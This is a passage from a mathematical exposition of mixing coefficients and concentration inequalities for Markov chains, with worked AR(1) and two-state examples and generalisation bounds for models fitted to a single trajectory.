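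Averaging over π gives little weight to starting states that the chain rarely visits. With p = 0.000001 and q = 0.000099, the chain spends 1 percent of its time in state 1. The worst-case distance from π after m steps is 0.99 · 0.9999^m, while β(m) is 0.0198 · 0.9999^m, fifty times smaller. Wolfer and Alquier (2026) argue in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* that the average is the more natural measure for a chain in equilibrium, because the state from which it must mix again is itself drawn from π.

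The drawback of the average is that one small value of β does not guarantee fast decay afterwards. In the example, β(1) is already below 0.02, yet β takes about 23,000 steps to fall by a factor of ten. A mixing time t_mix, by contrast, bounds the whole sequence, because it implies β(m) ≤ 2 · 2^{−m/t_mix} for every m.

### From geometric ergodicity to an exponential rate

Putting the definition of geometric ergodicity into the formula for β(m) gives

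β(m) ≤ ρ^m · ∫ C(x) π(dx) = η·e^{−γm}, with η = ∫ C(x) π(dx) and γ = log(1/ρ).

This is useful only if the constant C(x) has a finite average under π. In the AR(1) process it does. The constant found earlier is half the square root of a sum, x²/v plus a fixed term, and x²/v averages to 1 under π. Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average,

β(m) ≤ ½·√( 1 + a²/(2(1−a²)) )·|a|^m.

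For a = 0.5 this is 0.54 · 0.5^m, and for a = 0.9 it is 0.89 · 0.9^m. This process has an infinite mixing time, but its β-mixing coefficients decay exponentially with small constants.

The definition of geometric ergodicity does not require C to have a finite average. Since no distance exceeds 1, the average distance is at most the average of the smaller of 1 and C(x)ρ^m. This bound goes to zero, but perhaps slowly. If the probability under π that C exceeds s fell only like 1/log s, the bound would fall only like 1/m. But as Meitz and Saikkonen recount, Nummelin and Tuominen proved in 1982 that the average distance itself decays exponentially for every geometrically ergodic chain.

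A result of Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues leads to the same conclusion another way. They show that where geometric ergodicity is equivalent to V-uniform ergodicity, one can always choose V with a finite average π(V). Wolfer and Alquier show that the V-uniform bound then gives β(m) ≤ ½·C·π(V)·ρ^m, where C no longer depends on x. If the drift condition PV ≤ λV + b·1_S is known, averaging both sides over π gives π(V) ≤ b/(1−λ).

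The converse also holds. If β(m) ≤ ηe^{−γm}, then by Markov's inequality, the states x for which ‖P^m(x,·) − π‖ exceeds e^{−γm/2} have total probability at most ηe^{−γm/2} under π. These probabilities have a finite sum over m, so for almost every x, the distance exceeds e^{−γm/2} for only finitely many m. A large enough C(x) therefore makes the distance at most C(x)e^{−γm/2} for every m. Thus, for a stationary Markov chain, geometric ergodicity and exponential β-mixing are the same assumption, as Bradley states in his survey.

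A learner's path may start from a fixed state instead of from π. Meitz and Saikkonen show that β(m) still decays exponentially if the Lyapunov function V has a finite mean under the starting distribution. This condition holds for any fixed state where V is finite. A simpler remedy is to discard the first s observations. The distribution of the whole remaining path then differs from that of a stationary path by at most ‖P^s(x,·) − π‖. For the AR(1) process with a = 0.5, started ten standard deviations from the mean, discarding 13 observations brings this distance below 0.001. The analysis below assumes a stationary start.

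### Why β-mixing and not a neighbouring condition

Two other coefficients are common in the literature. Let A be any event in the past and B any event in the future, m steps apart. Then

α(m) = sup |P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)|,

φ(m) = sup |P(B given A) − P(B)|, over events A of positive probability.

Bradley orders the coefficients as 2α(m) ≤ β(m) ≤ φ(m), so φ-mixing implies β-mixing, which implies α-mixing. The definition of α uses only events of the form "A happened and B will happen", while that of β uses any event that involves past and future jointly. The definition of φ conditions on past events, however rare.

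In a stationary Markov chain, φ(m) is the largest distance ‖P^m(x,·) − π‖ over starting states x, ignoring a set of states with probability zero under π. φ-mixing is therefore the same as uniform ergodicity, except on such a set. For the AR(1) process, α(m) is about 0.16·|a|^m and β(m) about 0.32·|a|^m for large m, but φ(m) equals 1 for every m, so the process is α-mixing and β-mixing but not φ-mixing. On a finite state space, all three coefficients decay exponentially for any irreducible and aperiodic chain, so the distinction matters less.

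Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, report an argument by Vidyasagar that β-mixing is "just the right" assumption for machine learning, because several results for independent data then carry over. A generalisation bound has to control the event that some model in the class has a misleadingly low training error. This event depends on all the observations at once and does not split into a condition on the past and a condition on the future. A small β limits how much dependence can change the probability of any such event, which is why the results carry over. A small α does not do this directly, and Mohri and Rostamizadeh remark that the results known under α-mixing seem to need an exponential rate. Their bound for φ-mixing avoids the additive term that β-mixing brings, but φ-mixing excludes processes like AR(1).

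Shalizi and Kontorovich likewise trace the importance of β-mixing for learning to Yu's theorem, which extends to β-mixing data bounds that hold for every distribution of independent data. But in *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, Shalizi suspects that many results do not need such strong conditions, though he calls this a hunch with no evidence behind it.

*High-Dimensional Markov-Switching Ordinary Differential Processes* (2025) notes that β-mixing is hard to verify for a process known only through its observations, then derives it from geometric ergodicity. Assuming a Markov chain is useful in practice because a drift condition and a minorisation condition are together enough to establish β-mixing. Both conditions involve only the transition kernel over a fixed number of steps, whereas β-mixing concerns the dependence between entire pasts and futures.

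### Labels and noisy observations

Often the learner does not observe the state directly. Suppose it observes Y_t = g(X_t, ξ_t), where the noise variables ξ_t are independent of each other and of the chain. The noise adds no dependence between past and future, so the β-mixing coefficients of the observations are at most those of the chain. The same bound holds for labelled examples (X_t, Y_t) when each label depends only on the current state and fresh noise.

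The exponential bound on β(m) doesn't require the observations themselves to form a Markov chain. It holds, for example, when a sensor reads an AR(1) process with independent errors, even though older readings give information about the present state that the latest reading lacks. If the sensor errors are correlated over time, they can add dependence of their own, and the state has to include them before the argument applies.

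For the chain of pairs (X_t, X_{t+1}), which matters for one-step prediction, the decay starts one step later. Wolfer and Alquier show that the coefficient for pairs at lag m + 1 equals β(m). Other models also mix exponentially because they have a hidden state that does. One example is autoregressive moving-average processes, in which each value depends on several earlier values and noise terms. *Joint universal lossy coding and identification of stationary mixing sources* (2009) cites a theorem by Mokkadem that the β-mixing coefficients of these processes decay exponentially if the autoregressive part is stable and the noise has a density.

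### Berbee's coupling

Under the best coupling of two distributions, the two variables differ with probability exactly equal to the total variation distance. The convergence proof used this distance only as a lower bound on that probability. In 1979, Berbee used the equality to construct independent variables that, when β is small, equal the original dependent ones with high probability.

Let V be a stretch of the past and W a block of later observations. For each value v of V, we can couple the conditional distribution of W given V = v with the unconditional distribution of W so that the two variables are equal with the highest possible probability. Let W* be the second variable. It has the same distribution for every v, so it is independent of V. Given v, the probability that W* differs from W is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and its average over v is the β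 coefficient between V and W. In a Markov chain it is enough to couple the first states of W and W*, because once these agree, the remaining states can be taken to be identical.

With many blocks, the copies must also be independent of each other. *Generalization bounds for nonparametric regression with β-mixing samples* (Barrera and Gobet, 2021) achieves this by working backwards from the last block. It first replaces the last block with a copy independent of all the earlier blocks, then replaces the block before it with a copy independent of both the blocks still earlier and the copy already made, and so on. Existing copies do not increase the probability that the next copy differs from its original, because they are independent of all the blocks not yet replaced. If neighbouring blocks are at least k steps apart, all μ copies agree with the originals with probability at least 1 − (μ−1)β(k).

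### The blocking method

A learner's observations are consecutive, so the proof has to create gaps between them. The idea goes back to Bernstein in 1927, and Yu made it a standard tool of learning theory. For n transitions and losses between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

1. Cut the path into 2μ successive blocks of k transitions each, so that n = 2μk up to a remainder.
2. Keep the first, third, fifth block and so on. The last state in one kept block and the first state in the next are k steps apart.
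3. Replace the μ kept blocks by independent copies. The replacement changes nothing except on an event of probability at most μβ(k).
4. Treat the average loss over each block as one observation. These averages are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean R(h), so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply with μ in place of n.

With probability at least 1 − δ′ − μβ(k), every model h in H therefore satisfies

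R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( log(|H|/δ′) / (2μ) ),

where R̂(h) is the training error on the kept blocks.

Suppose that β(k) ≤ 0.5^k, as in the AR(1) process with a = 0.5, that n = 10,000, and that we allow a total failure probability of 0.05, split equally between the coupling and Hoeffding's inequality. Blocks of length 13 are too short, because the bound on the coupling's failure probability is 384 · 0.5^13 ≈ 0.047, which exceeds the 0.025 allowed. Blocks of length 14 give μ = 357 and reduce that bound to 0.022. For 500 candidate models, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound of 0.118, compared with 0.021 for independent data.

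To get a guarantee for the training error on the whole path, a learner can apply the argument to the odd and even blocks separately. If the average over all the blocks is off by some amount, at least one of the halves is off by at least that much. The coupling error doubles, so the blocks need length 15, and the guarantee weakens slightly to 0.127.

### Why 357 and not 3,333

The mean of 10,000 states of this AR(1) process is as accurate as the mean of 3,333 independent observations, which is more than nine times the number of blocks. Both numbers are called the effective sample size, so the two uses need to be kept apart. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026), for example, uses the term for the number of blocks.

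Discarding every other block accounts for a factor of about 1.8. A block of 14 states estimates the mean as accurately as 5.2 independent observations, so the 357 kept blocks are equivalent to about 1,840 independent observations. The remaining factor of 5.2 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each block average. Its bound must hold even if a block average varies as much as a single observation, so each block of 14 counts as one observation.

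The blocks are also longer than they would need to be just to make the correlations small. At a = 0.5, the correlation between states falls below 0.01 after 7 steps. But the coupling has to succeed for all 357 blocks at once, with a total failure probability of at most 0.025, which requires β(k) to be below 0.00007.

Hoeffding's inequality ignores the averaging within blocks, so the guarantee here is better if the proof instead keeps single, widely spaced transitions, a variant that Barrera and Gobet also analyse. Keeping one transition in 16 gives 625 nearly independent ones and a guarantee of 0.089. Blocks become worthwhile when the inequality also uses the variance of the block averages, as Bernstein's does. For a loss with the same autocorrelations as the AR(1) states, Bernstein's inequality would lower the guarantee to about 0.06. Other inequalities avoid blocks.

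The next table repeats the calculation for stronger dependence, using β(k) ≤ a^k, which holds for the AR(1) process at these block lengths.

| a | Block length k | Kept blocks μ | Effective size for the mean | Guarantee for 500 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 357 | 3,333 | 0.118 |
| 0.9 | 75 | 66 | 526 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 574 | 8 | 50 | 0.79 |

In the last row the guarantee is almost worthless, since losses cannot exceed 1 anyway.

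The constant η matters much less than the rate. If the bound were β(k) ≤ 1,000 · 0.5^k, blocks of length 24 would be long enough, leaving 208 blocks and a guarantee of 0.154.

Requiring high confidence weakens the guarantee more than it does for independent data, because the term μβ(k) can be reduced only by lengthening the blocks, not by accepting a weaker guarantee. For a failure probability of one in a billion at a = 0.5, the blocks need length 38, which leaves 131 blocks. The guarantee is then 0.33, nine times the 0.037 for independent data. At a failure probability of 0.05, the ratio is about five and a half.

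### Choosing the block length without knowing the rate

All these calculations choose k using a known bound on β(k). Grunewalder and Khaleghi (2026) stress in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* that the quality of this bound directly affects the guarantee, which is why they estimate the coefficients from data.

Asymptotic theory does not need the bound. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026), which concerns very large neural networks fitted by gradient descent, evaluates the mixing coefficient at a lag of (log n)². Under exponential mixing, β at this lag is at most η·n^{−γ·log n}, which eventually falls faster than any power of n, whatever the value of γ. So with blocks of length (log n)², the coupling error vanishes as n grows, and the number of blocks is still nearly proportional to n.

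At a fixed sample size this choice can fail badly. For n = 10,000 it gives blocks of length 85, which is more than enough for a = 0.5, where 14 would do, and just enough for a = 0.9. For a = 0.99 the bound μ·a^k on the coupling cost is about 25, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound does not fall below 1 until n exceeds 10^38.

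## Concentration inequalities for averages along a Markov chain

Blocking works for any β-mixing process and hardly uses the Markov property. Three other methods use the transition kernel directly. The first rewrites the sum as a martingale, the second uses the spectral gap, and the third cuts the path into independent cycles. Each needs a different form of ergodicity.

We can compare them on a simple "sticky" chain, which at each step stays where it is with probability λ and otherwise draws a fresh state from π. The probability that it has made no fresh draw after k steps is λ^k, so the distance between its distribution and π is at most λ^k from any starting state. When π gives probability 1/2 to each of two states, this is the symmetric two-state chain with switching probability p = (1−λ)/2.

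### The martingale method

Let f be a function with average 0 under π and values between −1 and 1, such as a model's loss minus its expected loss. Write P^k f(x) for the expected value of f(X_k) when X_0 = x. Suppose that the chain is uniformly ergodic with constants C and ρ, and take C to be at least 1/2. The average of f under π is 0, and the averages of such a function under two distributions differ by at most twice their total variation distance, so

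|P^k f(x)| ≤ 2Cρ^k for k = 0, 1, 2, …

We can therefore add up these expectations:

g(x) = Σ_{k≥0} P^k f(x), with |g(x)| ≤ 2C/(1−ρ).

The number g(x) is the total amount by which the future values of f are expected to exceed their stationary average after a start in x. Applying P shifts the series by one term, so g − Pg = f. This is the Poisson equation. It turns each f(X_t) into g(X_t) − Pg(X_t), and regrouping the terms gives

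Σ_{t=0}^{n−1} f(X_t) = Σ_{t=1}^{n} D_t + g(X_0) − g(X_n), where D_t = g(X_t) − Pg(X_{t−1}).

Given the path up to time t−1, the expected value of g(X_t) is exactly Pg(X_{t−1}), so D_t has conditional mean zero. Sums of such terms are martingales, and Hoeffding's proof still works for them. Given the past, D_n lies in an interval of length at most w = sup g − inf g, so it multiplies the expected value of exp(s × the sum) by at most exp(s²w²/8). Removing the terms one at a time from the end gives exp(ns²w²/8), as if they were independent. This is the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. Since w ≤ 4C/(1−ρ), with probability at least 1 − δ

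(1/n) Σ f(X_t) ≤ (4C/(1−ρ)) · [ √( log(1/δ)/(2n) ) + 1/n ].

The chain can start in any state, because the 1/n term covers the bias from the starting state. For independent data the factor in front would be 2, the range of f, so dependence multiplies the required sample size by about (2C/(1−ρ))².

The decomposition goes back to Gordin in 1969, and Glynn and Ormoneit used it in 2002 to prove a Hoeffding inequality for uniformly ergodic chains. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) sharpens their inequality by bounding the martingale differences more tightly. Kachaiev and colleagues extend the inequality to functions whose values are vectors, possibly of infinite dimension, because their least-squares estimator depends on averages of vectors and operators. The extension roughly doubles the leading term.

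For the AR(1) process with f(x) = x, the Poisson equation has the solution g(x) = x/(1−a), and D_t is the noise at step t divided by 1−a. The variance of D_t is τ²/(1−a)² = v(1+a)/(1−a), which is the variance factor from the first section. So the decomposition itself does not increase the variance factor here, even though f is unbounded.

### When C depends on the starting state

Under geometric ergodicity alone, the same series gives only |g(x)| ≤ 2C(x)/(1−ρ), and g may be unbounded even when f is bounded. An example is the AR(1) process with a = 0.9, where f(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. Starting from a large positive x, the process stays positive until its mean has decayed to the scale of the noise, which takes about 22 more steps for every tenfold increase in x. So |g(x)| grows like 22·log₁₀|x|, the interval length w is infinite, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality gives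 no bound.

Under V-uniform ergodicity, we can still bound |g(x)| by a multiple of V(x), which controls the moments of D_t, but a Hoeffding-type bound requires a different argument.

### The spectral method

A spectral gap in L2(π) controls the exponential moment directly. Suppose the chain is reversible and let λ be the largest value in its spectrum below 1. Splitting a function h into its mean and the rest shows that, in equilibrium,

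E[h(X_0)h(X_1)] ≤ λ·E[h(X_0)²] + (1−λ)·(E[h(X_0)])².

For λ ≥ 0, the right-hand side is exactly the value for the sticky chain. The expected value of exp(s Σ f(X_t)) comes from applying one operator n times, and the inequality bounds that operator's norm by its norm for the sticky chain. The sticky chain is therefore the worst case for a given λ, so it is enough to analyse that chain.

León and Perron obtained the sharp result for finite reversible chains in 2004. Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, prove it for general state spaces without assuming reversibility. For a chain that starts from π and a function f with values between 0 and 1,

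P( |(1/n) Σ f(X_t) − π(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp( −2nε² · (1−λ)/(1+λ) ).

Here λ is the larger of 0 and the largest value in the spectrum of (P + P*)/2 on functions with mean zero, where P* is the kernel of the chain run backwards. The bound is Hoeffding's inequality with n replaced by n(1−λ)/(1+λ). For AR(1) with positive a, λ = a and the replacement is the effective sample size from the first section, so the substitution is valid after all for bounded functions of the state. The factor (1+λ)/(1−λ) by which the variance grows cannot be smaller in general, because the asymptotic variance of a function with values ±1 on the sticky chain can equal it.

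Using (P + P*)/2 matters for one-step prediction because one step of the chain of pairs (X_t, X_{t+1}) may leave the variance of a function unchanged. Miasojedow's earlier extension, *Hoeffding's inequalities for geometrically ergodic Markov chains on general state space* (2012), measures the gap by that one-step reduction in variance, so it gives no bound for pairs. With (P + P*)/2, a reversible chain with value λ gives (1+λ)/2 for the pairs, and the extreme case is a function of the form h(x) + h(y). The factor (1+λ)/(1−λ) then becomes (3+λ)/(1−λ), which is 39 instead of 19 at λ = 0.9. For the AR(1) process with a = 0.9, 10,000 transitions and 500 candidate models, the guarantee is 0.13, compared with 0.27 from blocking.

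The bound is weaker when the chain starts outside equilibrium. If the density of the starting distribution relative to π is at most some number N, Fan and colleagues multiply the bound on the failure probability by N. A fixed starting point in a continuous space has no such density, so one has to discard some early observations before applying the bound.

Paulin (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods*, deals with non-reversible chains by looking several steps ahead. His pseudo-spectral gap is

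γ_ps = max over k ≥ 1 of (1/k) × the spectral gap of (P*)^k P^k.

The gap of (P*)^k P^k is the fraction of variance that k steps are sure to remove from any function. For the chain of pairs with λ = 0.9, one step guarantees no reduction, but four steps remove at least 47 percent, so γ_ps is 0.117. For the original chain it is 0.19. Paulin proves that 1/γ_ps is at most twice the mixing time. His Bernstein inequality for a chain that starts from π is

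P( |Σ f(X_t) − nπ(f)| ≥ s ) ≤ 2·exp( −s²γ_ps / (8(n + 1/γ_ps)·Var f + 20sB) ),

where B bounds |f − π(f)|. It improves on a Hoeffding bound when f has small variance, as the loss of a good classifier does. For reversible chains he has a version whose leading term contains the asymptotic variance of the sum. Fan and colleagues found that his published proof was incomplete on general state spaces, and the current version of his paper contains a correction.

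In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) uses the pseudo-spectral gap to study how steep a model must be if it fits noisy labels too closely. The lower bound on steepness for inputs from a stationary Markov chain has the same rate as the bound for independent inputs. The gap affects only how large the sample size n must be, because the labels remain independent given the inputs.

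The spectral method requires a gap in L2(π), so it covers AR(1) but not the non-reversible chains that are geometrically ergodic without such a gap.

### Cutting the path into independent cycles

If a chain keeps returning to one state, the stretches between visits are independent and identically distributed. When no single state recurs, one can toss the coin from the coupling argument at each visit to a small set S with m = 1. If it lands heads, the next state is drawn from ν regardless of the current state, so the path starts afresh, or regenerates.

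In the sticky chain, every fresh draw starts a new cycle, and the state is constant within a cycle. At λ = 0.9 the mean cycle length is 10, so a path of 10,000 steps contains about 1,000 independent draws. The path average is only as precise as an equally weighted average of 526 independent draws, because it weights each draw by the random length of its cycle. The exact factor by which dependence reduces the effective sample size is the mean of the squared cycle length divided by the mean cycle length, which is again (1+λ)/(1−λ).

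A bounded function can have an unbounded sum over a cycle, since cycles can be arbitrarily long. Exponential inequalities therefore need cycle lengths with exponential tails, and this is what the return-time form of geometric ergodicity supplies. Adamczak (2007), in *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes*, proves that for |f| ≤ 1 with π(f) = 0 and one-step minorisation,

P( |Σ f(X_t)| > s ) ≤ K·exp( −(1/K)·min( s²/(nσ²), s/(τ_c² log n) ) ).

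Here σ² is the asymptotic variance, which equals the variance of a cycle sum divided by the mean cycle length, and τ_c measures the exponential tail of the cycle lengths. The inequality doesn't require reversibility, an L2 gap or a stationary start. But K is an unspecified universal constant, so one cannot compute a sample size from the inequality. If the minorisation condition needs m > 1 steps, neighbouring cycles are dependent, so the proof treats odd and even cycles separately.

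Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, put observed cycle lengths into the bound and give all the constants. Choose a cut-off u in advance. Let D be the total length of the completed cycles, H the sum of the squared lengths of those no longer than u, T the total length of those longer than u, and M one more than the number of completed cycles. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average over completed cycles differs from the long-run risk by at most

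[ 3√(H·ℓ) + 2u(ℓ+1) + M·b(u) + T ] / D,

where ℓ = log(J/δ) and J = 2(1 + ⌈log₂ max(1, n/u)⌉). The only term that the learner cannot compute is b(u), the expected contribution of cycles longer than u to the mean cycle length. Under exponential tails and a suitable u, it is of smaller order than the leading term. If the learner drops it, the formula still works as a training objective, but the finite-sample guarantee is lost.

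The bound assumes that the learner knows where cycles end. In a finite chain, the learner can observe returns to a chosen state. An AR(1) path never returns exactly to an earlier state, so the learner has to mark the cycles by tossing the coins, and tossing them correctly requires the transition density, which is usually unknown.

### Sample sizes on a two-state chain

The symmetric two-state chain with p = 0.05 has λ = 0.9. The goal is to estimate the long-run share of time it spends in state 1 to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, when the chain starts from π. From either state, the distance from π after t steps is ½·0.9^t, so C = 1/2 and ρ = 0.9. The cycle bounds use cycles that run from one visit to state 0 to the next. The mean cycle length is 2, the mean squared length is 42, and a cut-off of u = 200 is close to the best. The figures for cycles use typical values of the observed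 quantities.

| Method | What the method requires of the chain | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding for independent data | independence | 738 |
| Normal approximation with the true variance (no guarantee) | central limit theorem | 7,300 |
| Spectral Hoeffding, Fan and colleagues | spectral gap of (P + P*)/2 | 14,000 |
| Martingale with a Bernstein inequality | uniform ergodicity | 14,900 |
| Spectral Bernstein for reversible chains, Paulin | spectral gap | 18,300 |
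| Martingale with Azuma–Hoeffding | uniform ergodicity | 74,200 |
| Cycles, best tuning parameter known in advance, Banerjee and Alquier | observable independent cycles | 78,000 |
| Coupling, using every 93rd observation | known β-mixing rate | 81,500 |
| Cycles, no tuning parameter to choose, Banerjee and Alquier | observable independent cycles | 590,000 |

The two martingale rows use the same decomposition. On this chain the bound |g| ≤ 2C/(1−ρ) = 10 holds with equality. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does not use the fact that D_t is usually small. The absolute value of D_t is 1 when the chain stays put and 19 when it switches, and its variance is 19. A Bernstein inequality for martingales uses that variance and brings the requirement close to the spectral one.

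The difference grows as the chain mixes more slowly, because the Azuma–Hoeffding requirement is proportional to 1/(1−λ)² and the spectral requirement is proportional to (1+λ)/(1−λ). At λ = 0.99, the two requirements are about 7.4 million and 147,000, respectively.

The comparison somewhat favors the spectral bound, since this chain is its worst case and its variance factor is tight here. The figure of 590,000 for cycles is partly due to loose constants, but that bound requires much less prior knowledge. The spectral and martingale figures all assume known values of λ, or of C and ρ. Banerjee and Alquier also show that the effective sample size is of order n/m, where m is the mean cycle length, when cycle lengths don't vary too much relative to m. Here they vary widely, so n/2 would seriously overestimate the effective sample size.

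### Functions of the whole path

A learner often needs to control something more complicated than a sum, such as the largest difference between true and training error over a class of models. Changing one observation changes that quantity by at most 1/n. A function K of the path is called separately bounded if changing only the observation at time i changes K by at most L_i. For independent data, the probability that K exceeds its mean by s is at most exp(−2s²/ΣL_i²), by McDiarmid's inequality.

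In a Markov chain, changing one state also changes the distribution of later states, for about as long as the chain takes to mix. Applying the martingale argument one observation at a time gives n differences, each of which can be as large as the mixing time multiplied by the effect of one observation. The exponent then contains the square of the mixing time, as in the version that *Statistical inference for Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2025) uses. Paulin first groups the path into blocks about as long as the mixing time, so that there are fewer differences of similar size. The result is

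P( |K − E[K]| ≥ s ) ≤ 2·exp( −2s² / (9·t_mix·ΣL_i²) ).

The two-state chain has a mixing time of 7, so the task above needs 46,500 observations. For AR(1), the mixing time is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Dedecker and Gouëzel (2014), in *Subgaussian concentration inequalities for geometrically ergodic Markov chains*, show that geometric ergodicity is enough. For every irreducible, aperiodic and geometrically ergodic chain there is a constant M₀ such that, for every n and every separately bounded K, a path that starts from π satisfies

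P( |K − E[K]| > s ) ≤ 2·exp( −s²/(M₀·ΣL_i²) ).

They avoid the unbounded C(x) by changing how much of the path each step of the martingale conditions on. Let G_i be the expected value of K given the path up to the first visit to the small set S at or after time i. If the chain is outside S at time i, the next visit is the same for i and i+1, so G_{i+1} = G_i. The martingale therefore changes only when the chain is in S. The convergence constant is bounded on S, and the size of the change depends on the time until the next visit, which has exponential tails.

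Conversely, an irreducible and aperiodic chain with a stationary distribution is geometrically ergodic if it satisfies this inequality for all separately bounded K. The proof uses the inequality only for the number of visits to S. Suppose for simplicity that S is small with m = 1 and weight ε. The inequality implies that the probability of fewer than half the expected number of visits to S in n steps is exponentially small in n. Each visit gives a regeneration with probability ε, independently of the others, so the probability of no regeneration in nπ(S)/2 visits is also exponentially small. The time to regeneration therefore has an exponential tail, which is equivalent to geometric ergodicity.

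Geometric ergodicity is exactly the assumption needed for subgaussian bounds that hold for all bounded losses and functionals, at every n, with one constant. A weaker assumption may be enough for a particular loss, since the theorem does not imply that every average concentrates poorly on a chain that mixes more slowly.

Dedecker and Gouëzel leave M₀ unspecified. Havet, Lerasle and colleagues (2019), in *A quantitative Mc Diarmid's inequality for geometrically ergodic Markov chains*, compute a value and also repair a gap in the coupling lemma of the original proof, which affects chains with m > 1. They assume that for starts x in some set S, the return time T satisfies E[κ^T] ≤ Q with κ > 1 and the distance from π is at most L·r^t for all t ≥ 0, with L ≥ 1. Then for a path that starts in S, K exceeds its mean by s with probability at most exp(−βs²/ΣL_i²), where

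β = (1 − max(r, κ^{−1/4}))² / ( 16L·(5/log κ + 4QL) ).

This β, which is not a mixing coefficient, would be 2 for independent data. For the two-state chain, with S the whole space and the best κ, β ≈ 0.00004, so the task above would need about 36 million observations.

The formula also applies to AR(1). With a = 0.5, V(x) = 1 + x² and an interval S of 2.1 stationary standard deviations on either side of zero, the drift condition gives κ = 1.90 and Q = 5.41. The resulting β is again about 0.00004. This gives a valid bound where the mixing-time bound gives none, but it requires roughly 50,000 times as much data as independent sampling. The formula is mainly useful for proving rates, which is why Havet and colleagues wrote it, with Bayesian estimators in mind.

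### Unbounded functions

For independent data, Hoeffding-type bounds extend from bounded variables to any with normal-like tails, but this extension fails for Markov chains. Fan and colleagues prove this with the sticky chain, taking π to be standard normal and f(x) = x. At each step the chain stays where it is with probability λ, however high its current value, so with probability λ^{n−1} it never moves and the average equals X_0. The average therefore exceeds a level y with probability at least λ^{n−1}·P(X_0 > y). A subgaussian bound would require this probability to be at most exp(−cny²) for some c > 0, which fails for large n when cy² > log(1/λ).

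The AR(1) process has the same stationary distribution after rescaling, and its average is exactly normal, with the usual variance factor. It can stay high only if fresh noise pushes it up at every step, which becomes less likely as the level rises. The tails of f under π and geometric ergodicity therefore do not together determine whether a subgaussian bound holds.

An exponential inequality by Adamczak's method would need an exponential moment for the sum of |f| over a cycle. This does not follow from exponential moments for the cycle length and for f separately, as an example used by Dedecker and Gouëzel shows. Their chain on the positive integers jumps from 1 to s with probability 2^{−s} and then steps down by one until it is back at 1. It is geometrically ergodic, and its state has an exponential tail. But when the chain jumps to s, the states in that cycle sum to s(s+1)/2, so a cycle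 sum of size z has probability roughly 2^{−√(2z)}, which decays far more slowly than exponentially in z.

The bound can also depend on where the path went. In *Exponential inequalities for unbounded functions of geometrically ergodic Markov chains* (2015), Wintenberger allows the effect of changing an observation to grow with the Lyapunov function V. According to Banerjee and Alquier's summary, he assumes a geometric drift condition, one-step minorisation on the sets where V is below a given level, and finite conditional second moments. The bound scales the deviation by a quantity that includes the observed values of V, so it is wider for a path that has travelled far from the centre. A learner has to know a suitable V and some conditional moments of the transition kernel to compute the bound. With squared error, capping the loss avoids these requirements but changes the risk being measured.

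## Generalisation bounds for models fitted to one trajectory

A learner that chooses its model from a class needs the training errors of all the candidates to be accurate simultaneously. For a finite class, the union bound extends any tail inequality for a single average to all the candidates. Infinite classes need other arguments, and the mixing rate enters each of them at a different step.

### Finite classes

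Suppose that the path starts in π, losses lie between 0 and 1, and β(m) ≤ ηe^{−γm}. Cut the path into 2μ blocks of k transitions and apply the blocking argument to the odd and the even blocks separately, as before. The probability that the training error of any model in H over the whole path is too low by more than ε is then at most

2|H|·e^{−2με²} + 2μβ(k).

Now take k = ⌈log(ηn/δ)/γ⌉. This makes β(k) at most δ/n, and since 2μ = n/k, the second term is at most δ/k, which is below δ/2 for k > 2. Setting the first term equal to δ/2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model in H,

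R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( k·log(4|H|/δ) / n ).

Apart from small changes inside the logarithm, this is the bound for independent data with n replaced by n/(2k). The mixing rate affects the bound only through k, which is proportional to 1/γ. Since k also contains log n, the bound shrinks like √(log n/n) instead of √(1/n).

For 500 models and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a generalisation gap of at most 0.1 requires 461 independent observations. For the AR(1) process, the formula gives about 19,000 observations at a = 0.5, 149,000 at a = 0.9 and 1.9 million at a = 0.99.

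### Infinite classes

When H is infinite, the union bound gives nothing, and one needs a different measure of its size. Rademacher complexity measures how well the losses in the class can match pure noise. For μ observations z_1, …, z_μ it is the expected value of

(2/μ) · sup over h in H of |Σ σ_i·loss(h, z_i)|,

where the σ_i are independent random signs. Write Rad_μ(H) for its average over μ independent draws from the stationary distribution. Mohri and Rostamizadeh, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, prove that for a stationary β-mixing sequence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

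R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ Rad_μ(H) + √( log(2/δ′) / (2μ) ), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ−1)β(k).

Here μ = n/(2k) replaces n in both terms, and the mixing rate affects the bound through δ′. The bound applies only if the blocks are long enough to make δ′ positive.

The proof replaces the kept blocks with independent copies, treats each block as one observation, and bounds the largest value of R(h) − R̂(h) over the class. Changing one block changes this value by at most 1/μ, so McDiarmid's inequality controls its deviation from its mean. To bound the mean, the proof introduces a second, independent set of blocks and swaps each block with its counterpart at random, which introduces the random signs. Each block still contributes an average over k observations, but the last step bounds the complexity of these averages by that of single observations, so averaging within blocks does not improve the bound.

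For linear functions with weights of norm at most Λ and inputs of norm at most r, the complexity is at most 2Λr/√μ. This bound is √(2k) times the bound for n independent observations, or about 5.5 times for blocks of length k = 15.

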